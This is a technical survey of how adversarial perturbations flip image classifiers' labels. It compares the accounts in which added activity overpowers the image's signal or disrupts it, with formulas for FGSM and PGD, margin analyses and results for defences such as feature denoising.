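# How adversarial noise changes a classifier's answer: overpowering the image's signal or disrupting it

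## Adversarial perturbations and the two accounts of how they work

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-studied case is image classification. An attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and changes its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The network then gives a different label, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named these inputs "adversarial examples" and produced one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, an image classifier of that period, labelled every picture in one set of perturbed photographs "ostrich", although all of them were hard to tell from the originals.

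Random noise has a much weaker effect than adversarial noise. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. A person can hardly read the resulting images, yet the classifier still labeled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Researchers have given two accounts of how the altered pixels lead to a wrong label inside the network. In the first, the perturbation adds enough spurious activity to outweigh the true signal, which is still present. In the second, the perturbation weakens or rearranges the activity that carried the true signal.

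### From pixels to a margin

An image classifier is a chain of layers. The first layer takes the pixel values as a list of numbers, and each later layer takes the output of the one before it. A layer usually multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed offset to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit in the layer outputs one number, its activation, and the activations of the whole layer make up a vector, h. In a convolutional network, these activations form grids called feature maps. Each feature map holds the outputs of a single learned filter at every position in the image, so a researcher can draw it as a picture and see which regions produce strong activations.

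Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the whole classifier as

F = softmax ∘ Fₙ ∘ … ∘ F₁

where F₁ to Fₙ are the layers. The last layer produces one score per class, the logits Z(x), and the softmax function converts these into probabilities that add up to 1. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit is also the predicted label. The margin is the score of the correct class y minus the score of its strongest rival:

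margin(x) = Z_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of Z_j(x)

The classifier's answer changes when the margin, which is the correct class's score minus its nearest rival's, falls below zero. If the correct class scores 9 and its nearest rival 6, a perturbation has to overcome a margin of 3 by lowering the first score, raising the second, or both.

One of Carlini and Wagner's attacks directly increases the gap between the score of the class the attacker wants and that of the runner-up. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the optimisation stops once this gap reaches a chosen amount κ. With κ = 0, the image ends up so close to the decision boundary that another slight change may bring back the old label. Two successful attacks on the same image can therefore change the network's scores by quite different amounts.

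The activation change is a layer's activations on the perturbed image minus its activations on the clean, unaltered image. For a clean image x and a perturbation δ, it is h(x + δ) − h(x), where h(x) is the layer's activations on x. Much of the disagreement between the two accounts is about what this vector contains.

### How an attacker finds the perturbation

An attacker's budget is a cap on the size of δ. The two most common measures of size are the L2 and L∞ norms. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so a cap on it permits a few large changes or many small ones. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a cap of ε lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such norm matches human perception perfectly.

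A small L∞ budget allows a much larger L2 change, because an image contains many numbers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fooled a large image classifier with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so changing each by 0.007 gives an L2 length of about 2.7, nearly 400 times the change to any one number.

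Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific wrong label chosen beforehand, which is harder. An untargeted attack could in principle work by weakening the correct class until another class leads. A targeted attack has to put one specific class above all the others, which is difficult to do by weakening alone. Evidence about the two accounts from one kind of attack may therefore not apply to the other.

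The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x′ is the perturbed image, y is the correct label and θ stands for the network's trained weights and offsets. J is the cost, which increases as the network's output fits y less well. The gradient ∇ₓ J has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the cost changes as that value increases. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so every pixel value changes by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the cost. A targeted attack uses the cost for the wanted label t and replaces the plus sign with a minus to lower that cost.

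Goodfellow and colleagues arrived at this formula by considering a linear model. A linear unit with weights w outputs wᵀx, and a perturbation η adds wᵀη to that output. If there are n weights of average magnitude m, and each pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output grows by εmn. The total change therefore grows with n, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. Random noise isn't aligned with the weights, so its contributions cancel on average, which explains the unreadable digits that still got the right label. In logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation within the budget. When Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.25 on a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A perturbation of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits. In a deep network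 the formula is only an approximation, because the gradient changes as the image changes.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, deals with this by taking many smaller steps and recomputing the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, L is the loss (the same role as J), and α is the step size. The projection Π returns the image to the nearest allowed point if a step carries it outside the budget. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its clean value. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and attackers often run it several times. If it instead takes a single step of size ε from the clean image, it is the same as FGSM.

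Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, but the angles between the perturbations they compared were close to 90 degrees. An image seems to have many different perturbations of about equal strength, so studying a network's response to one of them covers only a sample. Those networks date from 2017, but researchers still use the attack regularly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran it with 50 steps and 5 restarts.

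### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

The "signal" in both accounts may be spread across many units rather than confined to a handful that respond to, say, wheels or fur. Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activate a single unit with those that most strongly activate a random combination of units, and found that the second group looked just as meaningful as the first. They concluded that the whole space of activations, rather than the individual unit, carries most of the meaning.

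Later work usually models a feature, meaning a property of the input that a layer represents, as a direction in that space. The layer's activations are then roughly a sum,

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where vⱼ is the direction for feature j and aⱼ is the strength of that feature in the image. This is a modelling assumption. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, distinguish the claim that some concepts take this form from the claim that all of them do, and the second has counterexamples in some models.

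A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as the image's true class, from one layer's activations while the network stays fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the tool and reported that classes become steadily easier to separate linearly at deeper layers. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in an accessible form, but later layers may not use it. Shi and colleagues point out that a nonlinear method can sometimes recover a feature that a linear one misses, so a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent.

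Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require somebody to name the property first. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for, and they can be wrong. According to Shi and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder may split one feature of the original network into several, and autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values have scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

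### The overpowering account and the disruption account

The overpowering account comes from Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that the budget limits the change to the pixels but not the change to the activations, which grows as it passes through the layers. Activations appear in places where the clean image produced none, and these "hallucinated activations can overwhelm the activations due to the true signal", so the network gives the wrong label. In their first example, a ResNet-50 network classified a photograph of a digital clock as a space heater after a PGD attack with a budget of 16 brightness levels out of 256. On the clean image, a feature map from the middle of the network is active mainly at the informative parts of the picture, while on the perturbed image it is also active over irrelevant regions.

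Xie and colleagues acknowledged that they could easily see the noise in pictures of feature maps but found it hard to quantify, particularly across models, because a different architecture or training method can change the scale of every activation. They also assumed that a strong activation indicates meaningful content in the image, and without that assumption a noisy feature map does not explain a wrong label. They then built layers that filter such noise, with some success against attacks, but their account of the mechanism is an interpretation of the pictures.

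Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) proposed the disruption account in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*. They treated a network's response to one image as a graph. Each connection between two units is weighted by the absolute value of the sending unit's activation multiplied by the connection's strength, so the heaviest connections trace the main routes by which that image affects the output. They analyzed the topology of these graphs and concluded that a perturbation succeeds by altering the "dominant activation structures" that the original image produces. On this view, the perturbation travels along routes already active for the clean image and changes what reaches the later layers.

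Gebhart and colleagues offered this as an alternative to an earlier hypothesis that perturbations add activity belonging to the wrong class. Xie and colleagues had not quite claimed that, since spurious activity scattered over an empty background might outweigh the true signal without resembling any particular class. Gebhart and colleagues also report, in an appendix, that most of their adversarial images added connections to the graph. So the two accounts are less opposed than their wording suggests, and the same perturbed image could easily show both effects.

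The two accounts disagree about whether the added activity or the weakened signal removes the network's margin. To decide between them, we would need to know whether the label would still have flipped if the extra activity had been present but the clean signal had stayed intact, and whether it would have flipped if the signal had weakened and nothing had been added. Pictures of feature maps and counts of connections cannot settle this by themselves, so both accounts are best treated as claims that still need testing.

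### Two senses of "interference"

The word "interference" has two meanings in this area. In the first, which is the same as the disruption account, noise from the perturbation disturbs the clean image's activity pattern, much as static disturbs a radio broadcast.

The second meaning concerns features disturbing one another. If two feature directions overlap, activity in one produces a false reading of the other. Stevinson and colleagues write the reading of feature j, for directions of length 1, as

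vⱼᵀh = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼᵀvᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

The first term is the feature's own strength. The second is feature interference, to which every other active feature contributes in proportion to its overlap with feature j. The overlap can be positive or negative. Some overlap is unavoidable when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) connected superposition with adversarial examples.

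Overlaps between features can be positive or negative, so interference can add activity or remove it. In an invented example, a clean photograph has the feature "clock" at strength 1 and "heater" at 0, and the two directions do not overlap. A third feature, "grille", overlaps with "clock" by −0.4 and with "heater" by 0.5. A perturbation that raises only "grille", to 1.2, lowers the clock reading to 0.52 and raises the heater reading to 0.60. If the network picks the class with the higher reading, the label changes from clock to heater. The clock feature still has strength 1, so one could say that added activity outweighed an intact signal. Looking only at the readings, one could also say that the signal was cut nearly in half.

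Published versions of the feature-interference idea differ on whether an attack only adds activity or also suppresses it. NCC Group, a security consultancy, hypothesises that training teaches a model to allow for interference between features that commonly occur together, but that an unusual combination may add activity to an absent feature until later layers treat it as active. Stevinson and colleagues describe attacks that both amplify the wrong class and suppress the right one. Feature interference could therefore cause either overpowering or disruption, so evidence for it does not automatically favour one account. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved how commonly interference causes adversarial vulnerability in ordinary deep networks.

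## How to tell added activity from a lost signal

To test the two accounts, we need to state them in terms of measurable quantities. This takes care, because several common measurements come out nearly the same whether an attack adds activity or removes the signal.

### Size and direction of the activation change

Let Δₗ = hₗ(x + δ) − hₗ(x) be the activation change at layer l. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, use the same definition. Two numbers summarise this vector. Its relative size r is its length divided by the length of the clean activations, and its cosine c shows how far it points along them:

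r = ‖Δₗ‖ / ‖hₗ(x)‖

c = (Δₗ · hₗ(x)) / (‖Δₗ‖ ‖hₗ(x)‖)

A cosine of −1 means the change directly opposes the clean activity, and a cosine of 1 means it strengthens the same pattern. At 0, the change is at right angles to the clean activity. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so a change that only switches on silent units has a cosine of exactly 0, while one that only turns down active units has a negative cosine. If r is the size of the change relative to the clean activity and c is the cosine, the layer's strength along the clean direction becomes 1 + rc times the original. With r = 0.5 and c = −0.8, it falls to 0.6 times the original.

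Dividing by the clean length matters because some layers have much larger activations than others. *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) instead divides the Euclidean distance between clean and perturbed feature maps by the number of values in the map. This corrects for the map's size but not for how strongly the layer's units normally respond.

Researchers often report a different cosine, the one between the clean activations and the perturbed activations. It depends on r and c together:

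cos(hₗ(x), hₗ(x + δ)) = (1 + rc) / √(1 + 2rc + r²)

Mikriukov and colleagues found values near 0.2 in the last layers of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and MobileNet, under PGD and a closely related attack. Two different changes could produce that number. If the change is at right angles to the clean activations, the whole clean pattern remains and r must be about 4.9, meaning the new activity is nearly five times as large as the clean pattern. If the total length of the activations stays the same, r is about 1.26 and c about −0.63, and only a fifth of the clean pattern remains. The first case fits the overpowering account and the second fits the disruption account, so 0.2 alone isn't enough to tell which account is right.

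The activation change has to be measured from two runs that both include the image, one with the perturbation δ and one without it. Because the network is nonlinear, its response to δ alone generally differs from the change δ causes when an image is present. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) compared a network's class scores for an image, for a perturbation and for their sum. With a universal perturbation, a single perturbation meant to fool the network on most images, the scores for the sum closely followed those for the perturbation alone. With a perturbation computed for one image, they followed the image's scores more closely, yet the network still gave the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues concluded that image-specific perturbations form features only in combination with the image.

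### Splitting the change in margin

The activation change covers everything in a layer, including activity that has no effect on the label. The class scores are closer to the question. Let y be the true class and k the class that wins after the attack. Then

evidence lost = Z_y(x) − Z_y(x + δ)

evidence gained = Z_k(x + δ) − Z_k(x)

The gap between the two classes shrinks by the sum of these terms, and k overtakes y once the sum exceeds the clean gap. We have to keep k fixed throughout, because the highest-scoring class other than y on the clean image may not be k.

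Suppose an invented network has only two classes, and a clean photograph of a cat gives cat evidence of 5 and dog evidence of 3. Four attacks could change the answer as follows:

| | Cat | Dog | Margin | Cat evidence lost | Dog evidence gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 5 | 3 | 2 | – | – |
| Attack A | 5 | 6 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Attack B | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Attack C | 3.5 | 4.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
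| Attack D | 2 | 6 | −4 | 3 | 3 |

Attacks A and B both move the margin from 2 to −1, and both change the evidence by a vector of length 3, a relative size of 0.51. Only B removes any of the cat signal. The cosine between the clean and perturbed evidence hardly differs, at 0.94 for A and 0.90 for B. The cosine between the change and the clean evidence separates them clearly, at 0.51 for A, which strengthens dog evidence that was already present, and −0.86 for B.

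Attacks C and D are harder to classify. In C, it took both the loss and the gain to overcome the margin of 2, while in D either would have been enough alone. For attacks like these, it makes little sense to ask which of the two caused the error.

Real attacks often move both scores. *Advancing Adversarial Robustness Through Adversarial Logit Update* (2023) reports the changes under a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The true class's score fell significantly in 99.69% of cases, while the score of the class that replaced it rose markedly. The paper notes that an attacker could design an attack that breaks this pattern.

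The balance also depends on the attacker's objective. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, tracked two ranks among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: where the old label ends up after the attack, and where the new label stood before it. They compared three versions of PGD on a network called ResNet-152:

| What the attack optimises | Labels changed | Old label's average new rank | New label's average old rank |
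|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the originally predicted class | 99.5% | 247 | 21 |
| Raise the least likely class | 88.2% | 90 | 594 |
| Close the gap between the predicted class and its strongest rival | 99.6% | 22 | 5 |

The first attack pushes the old label far down the list, and the new label is usually one that already ranked fairly high. The second raises a class from deep in the list and leaves the old label much higher than the first attack does. Ranks are a rough guide, because the old label can also drop when other classes rise. Still, the two attacks differ enough that it would be misleading to treat one attack as representative of all attacks.

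Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, found a similar split in the pixels. Untargeted attacks mostly produced a "masking effect", a faint negative of the object that lowers its contrast, while targeted attacks mostly produced a "generation effect", which adds features of another class. The masking pattern became visible only after they averaged perturbations from 270 networks. People identified the original object from the averaged perturbation alone 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The averaged perturbations still fooled networks, but an average may contain a clearer pattern than the perturbation that fools any single network.

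One perturbation can suppress the true class's signal in some parts of an image and add activity for the target class in others. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) divided targeted perturbations into small regions and removed the perturbation from one region at a time. They measured how much the true class's score recovered and how much the target's score fell. They called a region suppression-dominated if the recovery was more than twice the fall, promotion-dominated if the fall was more than twice the recovery, and balanced otherwise. In an attack that made the classifier label a badger as a computer, most regions mainly raised the computer score.

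The two terms of the margin can even conflict. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) ran PGD on each term separately, against five networks that earlier researchers had trained to resist attacks. On four of them, an attack that only raised the strongest rival's score succeeded more often than one that used the whole margin. In one example, the attack could succeed by moving the image in a direction that *increased* the true class's score, because the rival's score grew faster. At least at the output, this is literally overpowering. They found much less conflict between the terms in an ordinary network without such training.

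### Why the two kinds of evidence need separate directions

Suppose the network stores only cat evidence minus dog evidence. The clean image gives 2, and attacks A and B both give −1, so measuring this number can't show whether the cat signal survived. Finding out is possible only where cat evidence and dog evidence have separate directions.

The same problem arises in research on language models. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the difference between the right and wrong answers' scores can improve because the right answer's score rose or because the wrong answer's score fell. The log-probability of the right answer can also rise because that answer's score rose or because its competitors' scores fell.

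Probabilities hide the distinction too. Softmax computes the probability of class i as

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ)

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Attack A ends with scores of (5, 6) and attack B with (2, 3). Each of A's scores is 3 higher than B's, so both attacks give the cat a probability of 27%.

This is also a problem for the split in the previous section. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) writes each class score as Z_y(x) = w_y · φ(x), where φ(x) is the last hidden layer's activations and w_y is the weight vector for class y. Adding the same vector u to every class's weights shifts all of an image's scores by u · φ(x) and leaves the network's probabilities unchanged. But the shift can differ between the clean image and the perturbed one. A shift of 0 on the clean image and −3 on the perturbed one would turn attack A into attack B. The usual training loss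 depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine which version of the weights we get.

Subtracting the average of all the class scores from each one removes this ambiguity. "Evidence lost" then means lost relative to the average class. This is reasonable with 1,000 classes but useless with two, because one class's loss always equals the other's gain.

Hidden layers are a better place to look, since they may represent an animal's ears, its fur and the background in different directions. *CIFS* (2021) reports that in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18, clean images strongly activate channels that support the correct prediction, while perturbed images tend to amplify channels that count against it. A researcher can track the two groups of channels separately, though this is harder where features interfere because their directions overlap.

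### How adding activity can weaken a signal

Even with separate directions, added activity in one layer can become a lost signal in the next. Normalisation is the simplest case. Suppose a layer carries a signal of 4 and nothing else, and an attack adds unrelated activity of 3 at right angles to it. The total length becomes

√(4² + 3²) = 5

If the network then divides the activations by their length, the signal's share falls from 4/4 = 1 to 4/5 = 0.8. Later layers receive a weaker signal, even though nothing has removed any of the original 4. A researcher would therefore report a loss of a fifth if they measured after the division, but no loss if they measured before it.

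Networks differ in whether added activity shrinks the image's signal. Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, rescales the activations using statistics from the current input, so extra activity can shrink everything else. Batch normalisation, which is common in ResNets, normally uses fixed averages from training once the network is in use, so extra activity on one image does not shrink that image's signal.

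Shrinking the evidence for every class by the same factor doesn't change which class wins. If cat evidence is 5 and dog evidence is 3, halving both leaves cat ahead. Shrinking can change the answer when something else in the computation, such as a fixed threshold, doesn't shrink too.

ReLU units have such thresholds. Imagine a unit that receives the cat signal s, subtracts other activity a and a fixed offset of 1, and outputs

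ReLU(s − a − 1)

On the clean image, s = 4 and a = 0, so the output is 3. If an attack raises a to 3, the output falls to 0. The attack only added activity, but none of the signal reaches the next layer. A lost signal can also create new activity. A unit that outputs ReLU(2 − s) gives 0 on the clean image, but gives 1 if an attack reduces s to 1.

Competition between class scores produces a milder version of this effect. In attack A, the cat score stays at 5, but the cat's probability falls from 88% to 27% because the dog score rises. Someone who looked only at the probabilities could easily conclude that the network no longer detected a cat.

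So a weak signal late in the network is not by itself good evidence that the noise disrupted the signal. We also need to know where the signal first weakened, and whether extra activity appeared before that point.

### Counting active features

A sparse autoencoder lists the features that are active for an image, so a researcher can compare the lists for the clean and perturbed versions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that PGD raised the number of active features in the last block of a ResNet18 to 2.8 times its clean level, while FGSM left it almost unchanged at 1.02 times. The PGD result fits the overpowering account, but a total doesn't show whether the original features were still active. An unchanged total doesn't show this either, since an attack could replace half of the features without changing the number.

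The Jaccard index compares the lists themselves. It is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index, J, can still fail to distinguish the two accounts. Suppose the clean image activates 30 features. If an attack keeps all 30 and adds 30 more, J = 30/60 = 0.5. If it keeps 20 and replaces the other 10, J is also 20/40 = 0.5. The number of clean features that survive, 30 in the first case and 20 in the second, is much more informative here. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examines this number along with the total count, the Jaccard index and the average activation. It also includes images with random noise, which help separate the effect of an attack from the effect of noise in general.

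The rule for selecting "active" features can also make added activity look like a lost signal. If the comparison includes only the 20 strongest features, each new one displaces an old one, even if the old one is as active as before. *CIFS* counts a channel as active if its activation exceeds 1% of the largest channel's. An attack that greatly raises the largest channel's activation could therefore make other channels count as inactive without changing them.

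The autoencoder may also describe perturbed inputs badly. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested several language models by replacing one word in a sentence with a synonym. For a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, the Jaccard index between the top 20 features before and after the replacement fell to 0.27 in the worst layer. They also found large gaps between what the autoencoders reconstructed and what the model computed on altered inputs, especially in later layers. Part of the instability came from the model, whose next-token prediction changed in 21% of these substitutions. Image classifiers may behave differently, but it would be sensible to check the reconstruction error on perturbed images before trusting a list of features.

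### What each account predicts

The following table is original, unpublished analysis. Its predictions follow from the pure form of each account, and neither Xie and colleagues nor Gebhart and colleagues set them out this way. In the last row, "restoring" means copying activations from the clean image into the network while it processes the perturbed one.

| Measurement | Overpowering account | Disruption account | Complication |
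|---|---|---|---|
| Relative size of the activation change | Large, perhaps well above 1 in later layers | Can stay below 1, since removing the entire clean pattern gives exactly 1 | A small change can flip the label if it lies in a direction that strongly affects the class scores |
| Cosine of the change with the clean activations | Near 0 or positive | Negative | Losing irrelevant background activity also makes it negative |
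| Number of active features | Rises, and the clean features stay active | Clean features weaken or switch off, and the total may rise or fall | Weakening one feature can switch on others |
| Probe accuracy for the true class | Stays high | Falls | A probe that picks the highest-scoring class can fail only because a rival has risen |
| Effect of restoring clean activations | Restoring the clean image's features does not correct the label, but removing the added activity does | Restoring the weakened features corrects the label, even with the added activity still present | Restoring a whole layer that all later computation depends on corrects the label under both accounts |

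## How perturbations grow through the layers and fill them with activity

For the noise to overpower the image's signal, a pixel change of a few brightness levels must grow until its effect is about as large as the network's response to the photograph. This is possible because each unit adds up many small changes, and later layers add up the resulting changes.

### How small changes add up in one unit

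A unit in the first layer of a ResNet takes in a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker can increase this sum by raising the numbers with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. If every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1 and the attacker changes each number by 0.01, each change adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the sum, and all 147 together add 0.147. This is the growth of εmn that Goodfellow and colleagues described, with ε = 0.01, m = 0.1 and n = 147.

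With random noise of the same size, the contributions mostly cancel, so their sum has a typical size of εm√n, here 0.012. The aligned change is therefore √n times as large, or about 12 times for this unit and 388 times for a unit whose inputs are all 150,528 numbers of a colour photograph.

Whether a change of 0.147 matters depends on how strongly the unit responds to the photograph. Suppose the pixel values, centred on zero, are about 0.5 in size. If their signs match the signs of the weights no better than chance, the clean response is typically 0.5 × 0.1 × √147, or about 0.61. The attacker has then changed each pixel by 2% but the response by 24%. If the patch matches the weights perfectly, the clean response is 7.35 and the attack changes it by only 2%. The attacker therefore gains an advantage from the large number of inputs only where the image matches the weights weakly, because otherwise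 the clean signal adds up in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography" (steganography is hiding messages in pictures), since a linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights even when other content is much stronger.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are almost linear, partly because designers choose components such as ReLU that make training easier. They took an image of a handwritten 4, moved it along its FGSM direction and plotted the scores of all ten classes. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε.

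They also tested training with random noise as a control. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images of handwritten digits at ε = 0.25, and training on a mixture of clean and FGSM images reduced the error to 17.9%. A network trained instead on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images. Training on random noise of the same maximum size evidently does little to protect a network against an aligned perturbation.

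*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. In 2025, Gorton and Lewis wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the field had no consensus on the mechanism. The arithmetic for a single unit is still correct, but it doesn't establish how much a perturbation grows across a whole network.

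### How later layers enlarge the change

A unit in the next layer might take input from 576 first-layer activations, from 64 feature maps at 3 by 3 positions. If pixel changes of 0.01 had moved each activation by 0.147 in the most damaging direction, and the unit's weights averaged 0.05 in size, its sum would move by 0.147 × 0.05 × 576, or about 4.2.

No attacker could reach that figure at every unit, because first-layer units share pixels and a pixel change that raises one unit may lower another. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly noted that a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of every class, so a calculation that treats each class separately overestimates the damage to class scores. They thought the overestimate was worse in a deep network with many hidden units. An attacker can use the gradient to find a workable compromise, because it accounts for all the layers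 at once.

Growth in absolute size doesn't yet show that the perturbation gains on the image, since a layer may enlarge the clean activations too. In terms of the relative size r, the activation change divided by the clean activations, one layer's effect is

rₗ₊₁ / rₗ = (‖Δₗ₊₁‖ / ‖Δₗ‖) / (‖hₗ₊₁(x)‖ / ‖hₗ(x)‖)

The relative size r therefore rises only if the layer enlarges the change more than it enlarges the clean activity. Even a modest difference can compound over many layers. If r starts at 2% and each layer multiplies it by 1.3, it reaches 133% after 16 layers.

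ReLU adds a further effect, which would occur even with an undirected change. Suppose a unit's sum is −0.2 on the clean image, so it outputs 0. A push of +0.5 makes it output 0.3, while a push of −0.5 leaves it at 0. If a layer has many silent units and the perturbation pushes them up and down equally often, the upward pushes create new activity that the downward ones don't cancel. Any sufficiently large disturbance should therefore create some spurious activity. To link this activity to the wrong label, an experiment has to compare the attack with random noise that disturbs the layer by a similar amount.

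### Measured growth

Liao, Liang and colleagues measured the growth in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) while trying to explain why a defence had failed. The defence was a denoiser, a second network that cleans each image before the classifier receives it. The classifier was Inception v3, tested on ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 16 brightness levels. The attacks used the gradients of the classifier, or of a group of networks that included it, but not the denoiser's.

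| Defence | Average pixel difference from the clean image | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 14.4% | 76.7% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.0360 | 36.7% | 58.3% |
| Denoising U-net, trained to restore pixels | 0.0164 | 13.8% | 75.3% |
| The same U-net, trained to restore class scores | Larger than for the attacked image | 69.2% | 76.2% |

The U-net that Liao and colleagues trained on pixels removed 62% of the pixel difference, but accuracy still fell slightly. To find out why, they computed the relative size of the activation change at each layer, using sums of absolute values instead of straight-line lengths. They averaged it over 30 images attacked with a four-step version of FGSM, and did the same for images with Gaussian random noise. The small perturbation left after denoising grew from layer to layer. At the top of the network, the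 change it caused was close in size to the change from the full attack and much larger than the change from random noise.

The comparison with random noise is limited evidence because Liao and colleagues give the layer values only as curves and don't state that the noise had the same size as the adversarial perturbation. Part of the gap could therefore come from a difference in initial size. Their denoisers are better evidence that direction matters. When they trained the U-net to restore the classifier's scores, its output images differed from the clean images by more than the attacked images did. Yet the change at the top layer stayed close to that from random noise, and accuracy rose to 69.2%. A much smaller pixel change was enough to fool the network when it still pointed in a damaging direction.

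*Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* (Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow, 2022) later confirmed this growth. It tracked the same kind of ratio under PGD, using straight-line length and small photographs from CIFAR-10. In an ordinarily trained network, the perturbation grew sharply relative to the clean activations as it passed through the layers. In a network trained on attacked images, it stayed much smaller. This paper too gives the layer values only as plots, from single training runs. Xie and colleagues retested their defence, which had won a 2017 competition, against the five best attacks from that competition with a budget of 32. It kept the correct label under all five attacks for only 0.04% of images.

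Growth in a perturbation's relative size fits the overpowering account, but part of any change may be a loss of clean activity. The change must include substantial added or reversed activity only if its relative size is well above 1.

### Feature maps and denoising blocks

Xie and colleagues relied on earlier measurements, including those of Liao and colleagues, for the growth with depth, and added pictures of it. The digital clock misclassified as a space heater was one of several examples from the third stage of a ResNet-50, and the others also show activity spreading into irrelevant regions. None of the examples includes a comparison with random noise, which can also switch on silent units.

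The more demanding test was to remove the noise and see whether accuracy improved. Xie and colleagues built a denoising block that processes a layer's feature maps in three steps. It first replaces the activations at each position with a weighted average over other positions:

yᵢ = (1 / C) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

Here xⱼ holds the activations at position j, f sets the weights and C rescales the result. The version that worked best, non-local means, averages over the whole map and gives more weight to positions with similar activations. The block then mixes the averaged feature maps with a learned 1×1 convolution and adds the result to its own input, so that the original activations remain available to later layers. Xie and colleagues added one such block at the end of each of the four main stages of a ResNet-152.

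They combined the blocks with adversarial training, the standard defence, in which the network learns from attacked images. At every training step they ran a 30-step PGD attack against the current network and updated the weights using only the resulting images. In the tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the network, including the blocks, and a budget of 16, and aimed each attack at a randomly chosen wrong class.

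| ResNet-152 | Clean images | 10-step PGD | 2,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.91% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ordinary training, with blocks | 79.08% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Adversarial training | 62.32% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Adversarial training, with blocks | 65.30% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The new system doubled the previous best accuracy under the 10-step attack, which was 27.9% for a different network. Most of that gain came from adversarial training and the larger network. A ResNet-101 without blocks already reached 49.7%. Adding the blocks to ResNet-152 raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points under the 10-step attack and 3.4 under the 2,000-step attack. Xie and colleagues don't report accuracy under attack for a network with blocks but without adversarial training, so we don't know whether the blocks alone would protect a network.

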